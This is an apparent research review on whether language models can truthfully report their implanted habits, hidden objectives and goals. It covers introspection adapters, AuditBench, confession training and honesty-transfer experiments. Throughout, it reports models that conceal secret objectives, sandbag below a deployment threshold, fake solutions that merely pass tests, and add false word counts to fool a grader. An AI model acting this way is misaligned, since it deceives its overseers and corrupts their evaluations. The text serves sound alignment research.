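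In July 2026, researchers avoided this by asking models which of several sentences they had altered. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-1B, a very small model, from 9.6% to 60.6%. On a withheld task, saying which of two sentences had been altered more strongly, its accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model went from well below chance to about chance. It may only have lost a habit that produced wrong answers, such as favouring one position.

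*Can LLMs Introspect?* examines what models detect when they notice an alteration to their internal activity. The researchers added a condition that left the internal activity alone but put an odd instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had been fairly good at distinguishing altered runs from normal ones, but they often classified the odd prompts as internal alterations too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish odd prompts from internal alterations. Both may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

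The same work argues that even a perfect score would not prove introspection. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity exceeds some threshold would be accurate, and the alteration would cause the report, but the rule would contain no representation of the model's own states. That might be enough for an overseer who only needs an alarm, but one asking about the model's reasoning needs to know what the unusual state was and how it affected the answer.

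### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

If a model's report draws on the process that produced its behaviour, the report and the behaviour should depend on some of the same parts of the network. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* tests this using Plunkett and colleagues' fictional decision-makers. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B only on choices and compared its reports with its choices during training.

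The model learned the intended behaviour well before its reports became accurate. After 1,000 training steps, its choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore act consistently on a preference it has learned while describing that preference badly.

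The delay may depend on the set-up. It did not appear in Gemma-4-31B, where accurate reports developed along with the choices or not at all. When Qwen3-32B was allowed to reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Smaller Qwen models never learned to report the weights, and the reports of those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up somewhat opposite to their choices.

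The accuracy of a model's reports seems to depend on where in the network the learned preferences are located. A network processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers disabled the trained changes layer by layer. In the later version of Qwen3-32B, whose reports were more accurate, the changes that mattered were five or six layers closer to the input than in the earlier version. Training the 40-layer Qwen3-14B on the same choices had not made its reports accurate when all layers could change, but its reports became much more accurate when the researchers allowed only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers to change. They hypothesise that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for the model's existing language mechanisms to use.

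To look for a shared cause, the researchers took the versions from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and taught each a new decision-maker, using a small adapter and identical data, and repeated this for 32 decision-makers. They then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports, and calculated how similar the two sets of contributions were. A similarity of 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the parts in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

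An intervention supported this finding. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and had the model do the other task. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is evidence against the idea that those models' reports just come from a separate stored fact. A stored fact that also guided the choices would produce the same result, but then the report and the behaviour would share a cause, which is what an overseer wants.

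The test is valuable because it never uses the content of the report, so researchers could in principle apply it where they have no answer key. At present it distinguishes groups of models but not individual ones. Many models with accurate reports had low similarity, and the researchers do not treat a low score as strong evidence against a report. Every accurate model came from the later version of Qwen and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so longer training might have increased the similarity for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A comparison within the earlier version avoids this confound, but across its 100 decision-makers the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about 0.2.

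### From edits to reasoning

A model's explanation of its reasoning usually implies how its answer would change if the prompt were edited. If a model says it chose B because the professor recommended it, removing the recommendation should make B less likely. If B stays just as likely, there is reason to doubt the explanation, and a model that regularly fails such tests does not explain its reasoning reliably. Passing is weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because different processes can respond to edits in the same way. For example, Claude gave a mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. Changing 59 to 58 changes the correct answer whichever method Claude uses, so its account would pass that test despite being wrong about the method.

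The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model copies the answer to an exam question from a hint, though it could have solved the question unaided. Without the hint, it would work out the same answer itself. "I followed the hint" would be a true account of its reasoning, but the scoring in *Would this change your answer?* would mark it as an error. Some of the poor results for open explanations could therefore come from the scoring.

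These difficulties are smaller when the question is which parts of the input mattered. If someone wants to know whether an applicant's name affected a loan decision, an accurate report of how changing the name affects the decision tells them most of what they need. Reports about the effects of edits explain less when the question is how the model combined the applicant's income and debts, and less still when the suspected cause is a thought that the prompt doesn't contain.

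*Would this change your answer?* gives an example of that last kind, in which a model behaves well because it suspects a test but never mentions the suspicion. No single edit cleanly removes a suspicion. The researchers defend checkable edits as a proxy because many of them depend on how the model interpreted its input, which is itself internal. But their main test set keeps only causes that an AI judge considered concrete, a filter that removed between a third and two-thirds of the claims. The models still improved when the researchers put those claims back, so the results do not depend on the filter. Even then, every claim described an edit that someone could make, so none covered a cause like an unspoken suspicion.

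Goals present a similar problem, because a model has them in every conversation and changing the prompt doesn't remove them. Plunkett and colleagues' weights are more like goals in this respect, since they belong to the model and affect many choices. But the researchers could measure those weights only because they had decided in advance which five attributes each choice would involve, and nobody has a comparable list of a model's possible goals.

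## Withheld facts about implanted behaviours and aims

Plunkett and colleagues could check a model's account of its preferences because they had instilled those preferences themselves. Researchers can do the same with habits that show up in ordinary conversation, such as flattering every user, and with aims that underlie several habits. An implanted aim is the closest checkable stand-in for a goal, because researchers can compare the model's answer to "What are you trying to achieve?" with the aim they recorded in advance.

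Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted habits in models because correct answers for training self-reports are scarce. For most habits, they wrote a description, instructed a model to behave that way, and kept the replies that showed the habit. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those replies, without the instruction, so that it learned the habit from examples. The description served as the correct answer for the copy's self-reports.

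The answer key records what the researchers meant to teach, which may differ from what the model learned. They deliberately made some habits rare, including them in only 6% to 15% of the training examples, and some copies never showed their habit in testing. Shenoy and colleagues kept those copies because excluding them did not clearly change the results. They were therefore training these copies to report a habit that appeared in their training data but not in their measured behaviour. Such a report would help someone studying what went into a model's training, but it would mislead anyone using it to predict what the model will do.

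### Habits that models describe without practice

Betley, Bao and colleagues showed in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that a model can sometimes describe a habit it learned only from examples, without any training on questions about itself. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of that paper's experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). In the first, a model learned to prefer gambles to safe payments, and in the second, a model learned to write insecure code. The third used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a person to say a particular word without saying it first or revealing what it is trying to do.

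The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The model trained on gambles described itself correctly every time, and the one trained on insecure code did so 82% of the time. In the word game, models identified their target word in 72% of replies when it was "ring" and in 68% when it was "spring".

The word game is the most relevant to goals, because the model pursues an aim in its conversations and is asked "What word do you want the user to say?" But a model that has learned to steer every conversation towards jewellery and weddings might answer "ring" just because the word is on topic.

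A similar doubt applies to the other two experiments. Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with one fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity and got nearly the same self-descriptions. A pattern that makes a model favour gambles may also make it favour the word "risk" in any answer about preferences. The sample questions in the paper are all about the model itself, so they cannot rule this out. Asking what a typical AI assistant prefers would help. The patterns for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced correct self-descriptions at most 22% of the time. These experiments therefore provide no evidence of a general capacity for self-description that any fine-tuning activates.

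*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), provides a larger test, with 56 models for comparing methods of uncovering hidden behaviour. The models have 14 habits between them, including flattery, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their habit from example conversations, and the rest from documents about fictional evaluations in which the habit had appeared.

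Before training all of these models not to admit their habits, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models trained on documents admitted them on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The document-trained models could have been repeating descriptions of their behaviour from their training data. The conversation-trained models were trained only on examples, so their 9% is better evidence for the ability that Betley and colleagues described, though it is a low rate to rely on.

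### Training one adapter across many models

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make this ability more reliable. They built nearly 700 variants of Llama-3.3-70B in eight categories. One variant mentions tidal pools in every context, another always picks the cheapest home, and another adds errors when someone asks it to fix spelling. Some play a character, such as an adviser who plays down fire risks. The researchers then trained a single introspection adapter to work on any variant:

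1. Load the original model with the small set of weights that gives one variant its habit, and freeze both.
2. Add the introspection adapter, which is the same for every variant.
3. Ask a general question, such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?"
4. Adjust the introspection adapter, and nothing else, to make the correct description more likely.
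5. Repeat with other variants and questions.

The training minimises this loss:

loss(A) = − average of log p(y | x), using the model M + Δᵢ + A

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the set of weights that gives variant i its habit, and A is the introspection adapter. The question is x and the correct description is y, so p(y | x) is the probability that the combined model would answer the question with exactly that description. The average runs over all variants and questions. The loss falls as correct descriptions become more likely: a description with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and one with probability 0.05 contributes 3.0. Real descriptions have many words and far smaller probabilities than these examples.

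Many variants receive the same question but need different answers, so the adapter can do well only if its reply depends on Δᵢ, the part that differs between variants. To make shortcuts harder, the researchers rewrote training replies that stated a rule outright and, for several categories, mixed in ordinary conversations.

The first stage rewards correct descriptions but never shows the model a false one to avoid. The second stage shows it false descriptions through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers collected reports on the 10% of habits they had kept out of the first stage, and another AI model scored each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The better report in each pair had to score at least 7, and the worse one at least two points less. Other pairs used the correct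 description as the better answer and a description of an unrelated habit as the worse one. Adding this stage increased the rate of correct reports, both for familiar categories and for AuditBench.

### From familiar habits to unfamiliar ones

AuditBench is a withheld category for the introspection adapter, because its models have different habits and researchers trained them in different ways. In the standard test, an AI agent questions a model, uses its available tools, and makes ten guesses about the hidden habit. The run succeeds if any guess is right. With the introspection adapter as a tool, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity.

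The lead of six percentage points amounts to about three of the 56 models. It may have shrunk since, because the current version of the paper by Sheshadri and colleagues reports 58.0% for a tool in which a second AI model writes many text openings for the tested model to continue. If the two evaluations are comparable, the adapter performs about as well as a method that never asks the model about itself.

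When Shenoy and colleagues questioned the models directly, the adapter produced a correct report at least once for 50 of the 56. This test is lenient because each model answered many questions and the AI judge accepted loose matches. For example, the judge's instructions count "I have issues with response length" as correct for a model that writes very long answers. A better measure would subtract how often the adapter produces the same description for models without that habit.

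The researchers made a similar comparison for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. With the adapter attached, two models that sandbag claimed to do so in 33.0% of replies. AuditBench models, which do not sandbag, made the same claim in 15.8%. The difference suggests the adapter detected something, but a developer who saw one such claim would have little reason to believe it. The claims also tended to describe the password-based sandbagging in the adapter's training examples rather than what the two models did.

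False reports are a general problem. On models with no implanted habit, the adapter tends to report habits from its training set. Every variant in that set had an implanted habit, so training never rewarded the answer "nothing unusual". Shenoy and colleagues suggest teaching the adapter to abstain, but they do not solve the problem. In a side experiment, they trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions about named habits, and it answered more than 90% of them correctly. Recognising a fact that has been named seems easier than coming up with it, as with the causes of an answer.

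The adapter's training data also affects which kinds of habit it tends to report. Adding harmless characters to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench's more clearly misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict anything harmful. Such a bias can raise or lower a score without any change in the model's self-knowledge.

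Larger models did much better, at least on habits similar to those in training. For new habits from the trained categories, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

More varied training also helped, but again mostly with familiar habits. Going from one training category to seven raised the rate at which the 14-billion-parameter model reported such habits from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, its rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The comparison of model sizes did not include AuditBench, so that comparison is weak evidence that larger models would report unfamiliar habits as readily as familiar ones.

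### Habits already in the base model

Each of these tests uses the same original model throughout and adds the habit later, so an adapter could succeed by learning to detect what has changed. A developer who wants to know the goals of a finished model has a different problem, because those goals were there before anyone trained an adapter.

Shenoy and colleagues imitated this situation by treating an AuditBench model that already had a hidden habit as the original. They made new variants of it with other habits, trained an introspection adapter on those variants, and then asked the original model about itself. They did this with two models. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passes the tests. Neither model ever admitted its habit without an adapter.

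| | Correct reports for the two habits |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 0% and 0% |
| Adapter, habit already in the base model | 8% and 10% |
| Adapter, habit added after adapter training | 22% and 26% |

The middle row is the most relevant result so far for questions about goals. Every variant had the old habit, but the correct answer was always about a newer one, so this training should, if anything, have taught the model not to report the old habit. It sometimes reported the habit anyway, which suggests that the adapter does more than describe differences from a fixed starting point.

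The drop matters as much, because rates fell by more than half when the habit was part of the background, as a deployed model's goals would be. The 0% baseline was measured without an adapter, so it does not show how often the same adapter would describe these habits when attached to a model that lacks them. Lucky guesses seem unlikely for the programming habit, which is quite specific, but a lenient judge might accept a stock confession of flattery as a description of the other habit. Two habits are also very few, especially as both came from earlier fine-tuning on example conversations and not from the model's main training.

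### Sixteen habits but not the aim

Only one model in these tests had an aim that researchers intended to unite many habits. It is an open copy, built on Llama-3.3-70B, of the version of Claude that Anthropic's researchers trained to seek high scores from reward models (automated graders). The copy has 52 habits, each exploiting something that these graders score too highly.

Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions. It admitted two of its habits without the adapter and 16 with it, even though the adapter's training called for one habit per report. The researchers had never directly trained one of those 16 habits into the model, so the model had extended its behaviour to a new case and could report that too. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

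There are several possible reasons for this, and the experiment cannot separate them:

- The adapter's training answers described habits. They did not explain what a set of habits was for, so the adapter may have learned to report the first kind of fact and not the second.
- The aim may be harder to detect because it shows up only indirectly. Shenoy and colleagues call it less salient than the habits.
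- The model's makers had trained it to conceal this aim in particular.
- The model may not have an aim, only a collection of habits that looks purposeful to people who know how it came about. The habit it picked up by itself counts against this, though one such habit could also come from its likeness to the others.

A more direct test would be to create many variants, each with several habits that serve one aim. The adapter would be trained with the aim as the correct answer for some variants, and the aims of the others would be withheld. If the adapter then reported the withheld aims, the original failure was probably due to the answers it was trained on. If it still listed only habits, the failure would have a more fundamental cause.

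A list of 16 habits is still useful to an auditor, who might work out from it what the habits have in common. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams identified the original model's hidden objective using other methods. But an auditor who infers the aim from the model's behaviour has not tested whether the model is honest about its goals.

### Confession as a role

In August 2026, critics of the method asked whether the adapter makes a model examine itself or only makes it play the part of someone who confesses. They had existing patterns of internal activity for 275 personas and added some of these to the variants that Shenoy and colleagues had released, without the introspection adapter. The "spy" and "comedian" patterns matched and sometimes exceeded the adapter's rate of detecting habits, though the critics had predicted that "spy" would make models more secretive.

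The researchers also wrote the first words of some replies themselves. A misleading opening sharply reduced correct confessions, and a neutral one led the original model, which had no implanted habit, to make a false confession.

The critics' experiments were small and did not include AuditBench, where they think the adapter may prove more precise. The false confession after a neutral opening also occurred without the adapter, so it may come from language models' general tendency to continue whatever they have begun. The critics also leave open whether the adapter works by changing the model's persona, since steering models towards or away from the usual assistant character did not improve detection.

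One example raises a further doubt about the matching rates. A variant that structures every explanation as a circular journey was steered towards "spy", and its answer was that its conversations were journeys that come full circle. The answer is a fair description of the habit but also an instance of it, and a judge comparing it with the key would mark it correct whether the model was reporting the habit or only exhibiting it.

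The central finding still fits Shenoy and colleagues' own results. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal single-layer adapter kept 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and one fixed pattern of activity more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They conclude that the adapter draws out knowledge the model already has rather than teaching it a new skill, and they do not claim that it produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

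If that is right, whether the method extends to goals depends on whether a model can access knowledge of its goals as easily as knowledge of its habits. The successes and the false reports would also both be explained if the model were playing a confessing role, since it would then confess truthfully when it had a habit and make something up when it did not. An overseer also needs the model to say truthfully when it has nothing to confess.

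### Implanted and naturally arising aims

There is some reason to think that implanted aims resemble natural ones, since developers also shape their models by fine-tuning, and unwanted behaviour can arise at that stage. The introspection adapter learned from variants trained on example replies, but it also worked on models trained on documents and with other methods, so it does not depend on one way of implanting behaviour.

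But all of those recipes add a narrow change to a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may alter a small, easily read part of the network, which would make their models easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by implanting the same three harmless habits in different ways, at about equal strength. (A "model organism" is a model with an implanted behaviour.) In the most realistic version, they worked the habit into the data for one stage of the model's original training.

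Activation oracles, which are AI models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average across the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in the realistic version. They identified it 16.3% of the time when a model had learned it from another model's ordinary-looking replies. The models tested were very small, and an oracle's answers are not self-reports. Still, an introspection adapter also has to find traces of a habit in a model's internal activity, so its results on narrow implants may well be too optimistic.

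Implanting a behaviour can also make a model's self-reports look worse than they should. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a released model that follows a hidden rule about which cars to buy. The model was trained only on one-word answers, and it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. A version retrained on the same rule by another method could still hold a normal conversation. An experimenter who saw only the first version might mistake damage from training for dishonesty or a lack of self-knowledge.

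Researchers can use the side effects of fine-tuning to test a model's reports about behaviour that nobody chose. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. This raised the models' average harmfulness in unrelated conversations from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness also rose, from close to zero to 0.62.

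However, a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might call itself evil because that is the wrong answer. Models trained on insecure code are a better test, since their training didn't teach them to answer questions wrongly. Their harmfulness reached 0.39 and their self-ratings 0.36.

The researchers then retrained the trivia models on correct answers. Self-ratings fell to 0.14, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43, mostly because the two smaller models stayed harmful. Harmfulness counts the worst of ten replies, so the two scales differ and the gap is hard to measure exactly. Its direction is still worrying, because the smaller models' reports became reassuring while they were still behaving harmfully.

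Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had shared online, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how much fine-tuning had changed each model's compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. They trained introspection adapters to report these changes in nine categories and withheld the other four from training.

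The table shows how often models based on Qwen3-14B correctly said whether they had become safer, riskier or neither.

| Test | Always giving the commonest training answer | Classifier reading internal activity | Standard adapter | Modified adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, trained categories | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Familiar models, withheld categories | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
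| New models, withheld categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |

When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter did no better than always giving the same answer. The modified adapter did better on Qwen, but on models based on Gemma 3 it scored 51.9%, against 51.0% for always giving the same answer. A simple classifier was competitive with both adapters in several tests, although it cannot describe a change in words.

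The modified adapter performs better because it processes the original model's activity and the effect of the fine-tuning separately. It can do this when the fine-tuning is a detachable set of weights. But an aim that arose during a model's main training is spread through weights that also produce the rest of the model's behaviour, and there is usually no version of the model without the aim to compare it with.

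## Withheld facts the model has a reason to hide

A model that fails to report an implanted habit may not know about it or may be hiding it. Some experiments rule out the first explanation by asking about facts the model demonstrably knows, and use an instruction or an earlier round of training to give it a reason to hide them. If training on other questions then makes the model reveal those facts more often, it has probably become more honest, since it already knew them.

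### Starting from a model that lies

These experiments need a model that is dishonest on the withheld category before training. Suppose a model already reports its choice of file format truthfully 99% of the time. Honesty training on other questions could then add at most one percentage point, which a test of ordinary size would not detect. If the model instead started at 60% because it did not know the answers, its score might rise to 80%, but it would have gained knowledge rather than honesty.

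Researchers can separate the two as the MASK benchmark does, by asking each withheld question both neutrally and under pressure. In an invented example, a model answers correctly 95% of the time when asked neutrally and 30% of the time under pressure. After training on other categories, it answers correctly 60% of the time under the same pressure:

share of the honesty gap closed = (60 − 30) ÷ (95 − 30) ≈ 46%

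They also have to repeat the neutral questions after training, in case the model has learned new facts.

The trained categories must also include questions that the model would sometimes answer dishonestly before training. Rewarding a model for saying that Paris is the capital of France will not make it more honest, because it would have said so anyway.

### Admitting factual errors

*Spilling the Beans* uses a method called self-report fine-tuning, which teaches a model both to answer dishonestly and to admit it afterwards. The training set uses each of its 385 questions in two short dialogues, for a total of 770. The model answers correctly in one dialogue and incorrectly in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answer and the self-report in each dialogue.

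They then tested it on four long tasks in which it worked for a user while pursuing a second objective that its instructions told it to keep secret. In one task, it booked flights for conference visitors and had to choose a particular airline even though the fares were far higher. In another, it was a tutor that had to obtain the user's email address. The researchers also ran each task without a hidden objective, so a model that confessed to everything would score badly. Their detection score was:

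F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines recall, the share of runs with a hidden objective in which the model admits to having one, and precision, the share of its admissions that are true. Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After the training, its average F1 was 0.98, and it falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of the runs without one.

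To see whether the model would also reveal what the objective was, the researchers split each objective into three details. They counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of ten repeated interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The original model revealed none, even when the researchers inserted an earlier reply in which it admitted to having a secret objective. They also gave the trained model a decoy, an innocent second objective to mention if it was suspected. On three of the four tasks, this did not reduce the share of true details it revealed.

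The training data contained no hidden objectives or instructions to keep secrets, so the model's honesty had generalised to a very different topic and to a situation with much more pressure to conceal. But the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, where the model could reread it. The experiment therefore isolates willingness to disclose, but it is weak evidence about goals that a model acquired in training and may not be able to describe.

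The model had also been told to keep the secret, so becoming less obedient would by itself make it reveal more. When the system's instructions conflicted with the user's, GPT-4.1 followed the system's 72% of the time before training and 61% afterwards. The researchers think this drop contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. They recommend tests in which an honest confession breaks no instruction.

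Interrogations worked best when they started with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. Asking "What is your secret objective?" without that first step led to more denials. Questions about whether the model had done harm were the least effective. Some of the objectives were not obviously harmful, and the researchers also suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to call itself harmful.

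### Which errors the model learns to admit

Before this training, GPT-4.1 was already 99% accurate when asked whether its previous answer was true, so training on the admissions alone had almost no dishonesty to correct. With only that training, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any task. Training only on the first replies, which taught the model to give false answers, reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. The researchers suggest that the full method works because the false answers make the model less honest, which gives the training on admissions some dishonesty to correct.

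Another experiment separated what was true from what the model believed. The researchers chose very hard exam questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to say correctly whether each answer was true, and another to call its usual wrong answer true and the correct answer false, in line with what it apparently believed. Transfer mostly disappeared in the first version but largely survived in the second.

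This complicates experiments that train self-reports on measured behaviour. If Llama sincerely believed that it never gave way to pushback, training it on a label with the true rate would correct that belief. The training would not reward Llama for saying what it believed, and might even teach it to say the opposite.

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li, two of whom had worked on the original method, tried to remove its most obvious drawback, that it teaches a model to give wrong answers. To do this, they used mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They sampled ten answers to each question in a large multiple-choice test and kept the questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. They trained one version of the model to give and then admit wrong answers it had never chosen, and another to do the same with its own mistakes. They used the same questions and the same number of examples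 for both versions.

Researchers call training text on-policy if the model produced it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Chaurasia and colleagues therefore call the supplied errors off-policy, but *Spilling the Beans* calls the same kind of error on-policy because the model learns to produce it during training.

For a test under pressure, Chaurasia and colleagues inserted a right or wrong answer as the model's own reply, with instructions to argue for it and conceal any mistake. They then asked whether the answer was truthful and calculated:

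discrimination = admission rate after wrong answers − admission rate after right answers

The version trained on supplied errors scored 48 percentage points, while the version trained on its own errors scored 5, about the same as the untrained model. Without the added instructions, all three reliably admitted wrong answers, so the low scores reflect unwillingness to admit errors rather than inability to spot them. Training on supplied errors also worked much better on two of the earlier tasks with hidden objectives.

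However, the version trained on supplied errors also wrongly answered 48% of the factual questions that the original model got right, compared with 11% for the other version. (The researchers reported the original model's error rate on these questions as 9% in one place and about 0% in another.) A model trained by the original recipe got 43% wrong. *Spilling the Beans* reported no significant loss on three hard benchmarks, so the damage seems greatest on simple factual questions like those used in training.

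A developer could not release a model like that, but could keep a separate copy for audits. *Spilling the Beans* tested this by having the trained copy answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had done. The copy detected hidden objectives almost as well, but it revealed fewer details and was no longer robust to decoys.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference between the versions. One is that a model might believe its own mistakes, so learning to disown them would not be practice in honesty. They trained one version on mistakes that GPT-4.1 made only occasionally (13% of the time on average) and another on mistakes it made often (65%). If belief were the obstacle, training on the occasional mistakes should have transferred better, but both versions did about equally badly. Belief could still be the explanation, because the model found even its occasional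 mistakes somewhat plausible, whereas it had never chosen the supplied answers.

The results count against another explanation, that the model trained on its own mistakes learned only to reject its own answers. If it had, it should have accepted wrong answers from elsewhere, but both versions rejected 89% of those. It rejected its own wrong answers more often than the other version did (47% against 27%), which makes its failure to transfer more puzzling.

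*Spilling the Beans* suggests an explanation that neither test covers. Mistakes are not lies, so training on the model's own mistakes may never have created dishonesty for the admissions to correct. Researchers could check this by training each version on its first replies alone and measuring how much its admissions get worse. They would also need to repeat the comparison on other models, since all these results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from one training run per version.

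### Training models that already lie

A November 2025 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* took a more direct approach, using 32 models that were dishonest in various ways. In three of the five test settings, the models had learned in training to lie about particular facts. The researchers then trained the models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception, using data unrelated to the tests. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and certain prompts raised it further to 65%.

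This is a withheld category in the strict sense, because the training didn't cover the facts the models were lying about. The models were still dishonest almost half the time after training. If direct training would have made them completely honest, transfer recovered would be (52 − 27) ÷ (100 − 27), or about 34%.

The model itself wrote the first replies in this training data, as in the less successful version by Chaurasia and colleagues. So using a model's own replies does not prevent transfer, at least when the model is being dishonest rather than mistaken.

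Researchers gave all of these models their reasons to lie. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case, models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. General honesty training again increased the share of truthful answers, but no technique eliminated false ones.

### Confessions and thoroughness

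OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers the user and is then asked to confess. In its confession, the model must list the instructions its answer should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model doesn't lose any of that reward by admitting misconduct.

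OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so it does not show how often the model failed to confess when it had misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

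Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect the reward to favour honesty even if the judge is fallible. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing by a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in its confession might also work 50% of the time, but an honest confession may convince the judge more often because the model can point to exactly what it did.

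OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put a false word count after each sentence, which fooled the judge. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted almost all of its failures.

The argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to explain. One critic imagined a judge with a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it. Confessing to something trivial would then succeed 99.9% of the time and confessing to the tampering 95% of the time, so the model would earn more reward on average by concealing the tampering. The OpenAI researchers said they were exploring more powerful judges and a heavy penalty for omitting tampering from a confession.

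A researcher whose group at Anthropic had run the comparison of 32 models raised the more basic objection that confession training may make reports more thorough without making them more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without the training. OpenAI had found no deliberate omissions among the trained model's failures, and its researchers found none when they checked the untrained model. If the model was not lying in its confessions before the training, the improvement probably came from something other than honesty.

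The OpenAI researchers agreed that they had not chosen their tests to provoke dishonest confessions. But they rejected the suggestion that the model had simply learned what the training judge liked, because the final tests used different tasks and the judge looked for one specific kind of misbehaviour in each. The critic accepted this. The researchers did concede that the training judge seemed to prefer long confessions, which are more likely to contain something that counts as an admission. On some tests, the model had also become slightly more likely to confess to things it had not done.

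They also cited the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to deceive the judge without anyone intending it to, and still confessed. Interpreting that result requires knowing how honest the confessions would have been without confession training, and OpenAI had not run that comparison. One OpenAI researcher expected that accuracy would have stayed flat without the training. The critic thought it might have improved anyway, because in the critic's experience models that learn such tricks had not become more inclined to hide them. Another OpenAI researcher argued that trying harder to find the truth is close to honesty for most purposes.

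That may be true for routine mistakes, but thoroughness does little to help with a model that could report its goal but tries to hide it. Some later results also fit the critic's account. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The main change was that the model more often called its misbehaviour a failure, instead of only saying it was unsure.

The exception was a sandbagging test in which the model was warned that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The trained model appeared to confess less fully in this test. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but for questions about goals, the missing reason is the part that matters.

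### Whether honesty is a single trait

If honesty were a single trait, training a model to be truthful about one thing should make it more truthful about others, and training it on falsehoods should make it less truthful. In July 2026, two researchers tested this with Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model. They asked it to infer bloggers' gender from their posts, argue for its conclusion and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time.

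The researchers trained one copy of the model on 284 correct responses and another on the same responses with only the final answer reversed. In a further comparison, they used unaltered responses that were already right or wrong. They then tested the models on other tasks, including 90 questions about topics that the Chinese state censors.

Training on true answers had nearly the same effects as training on false ones. On the censorship questions, both reduced the use of official government framing by about 14 percentage points, and Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

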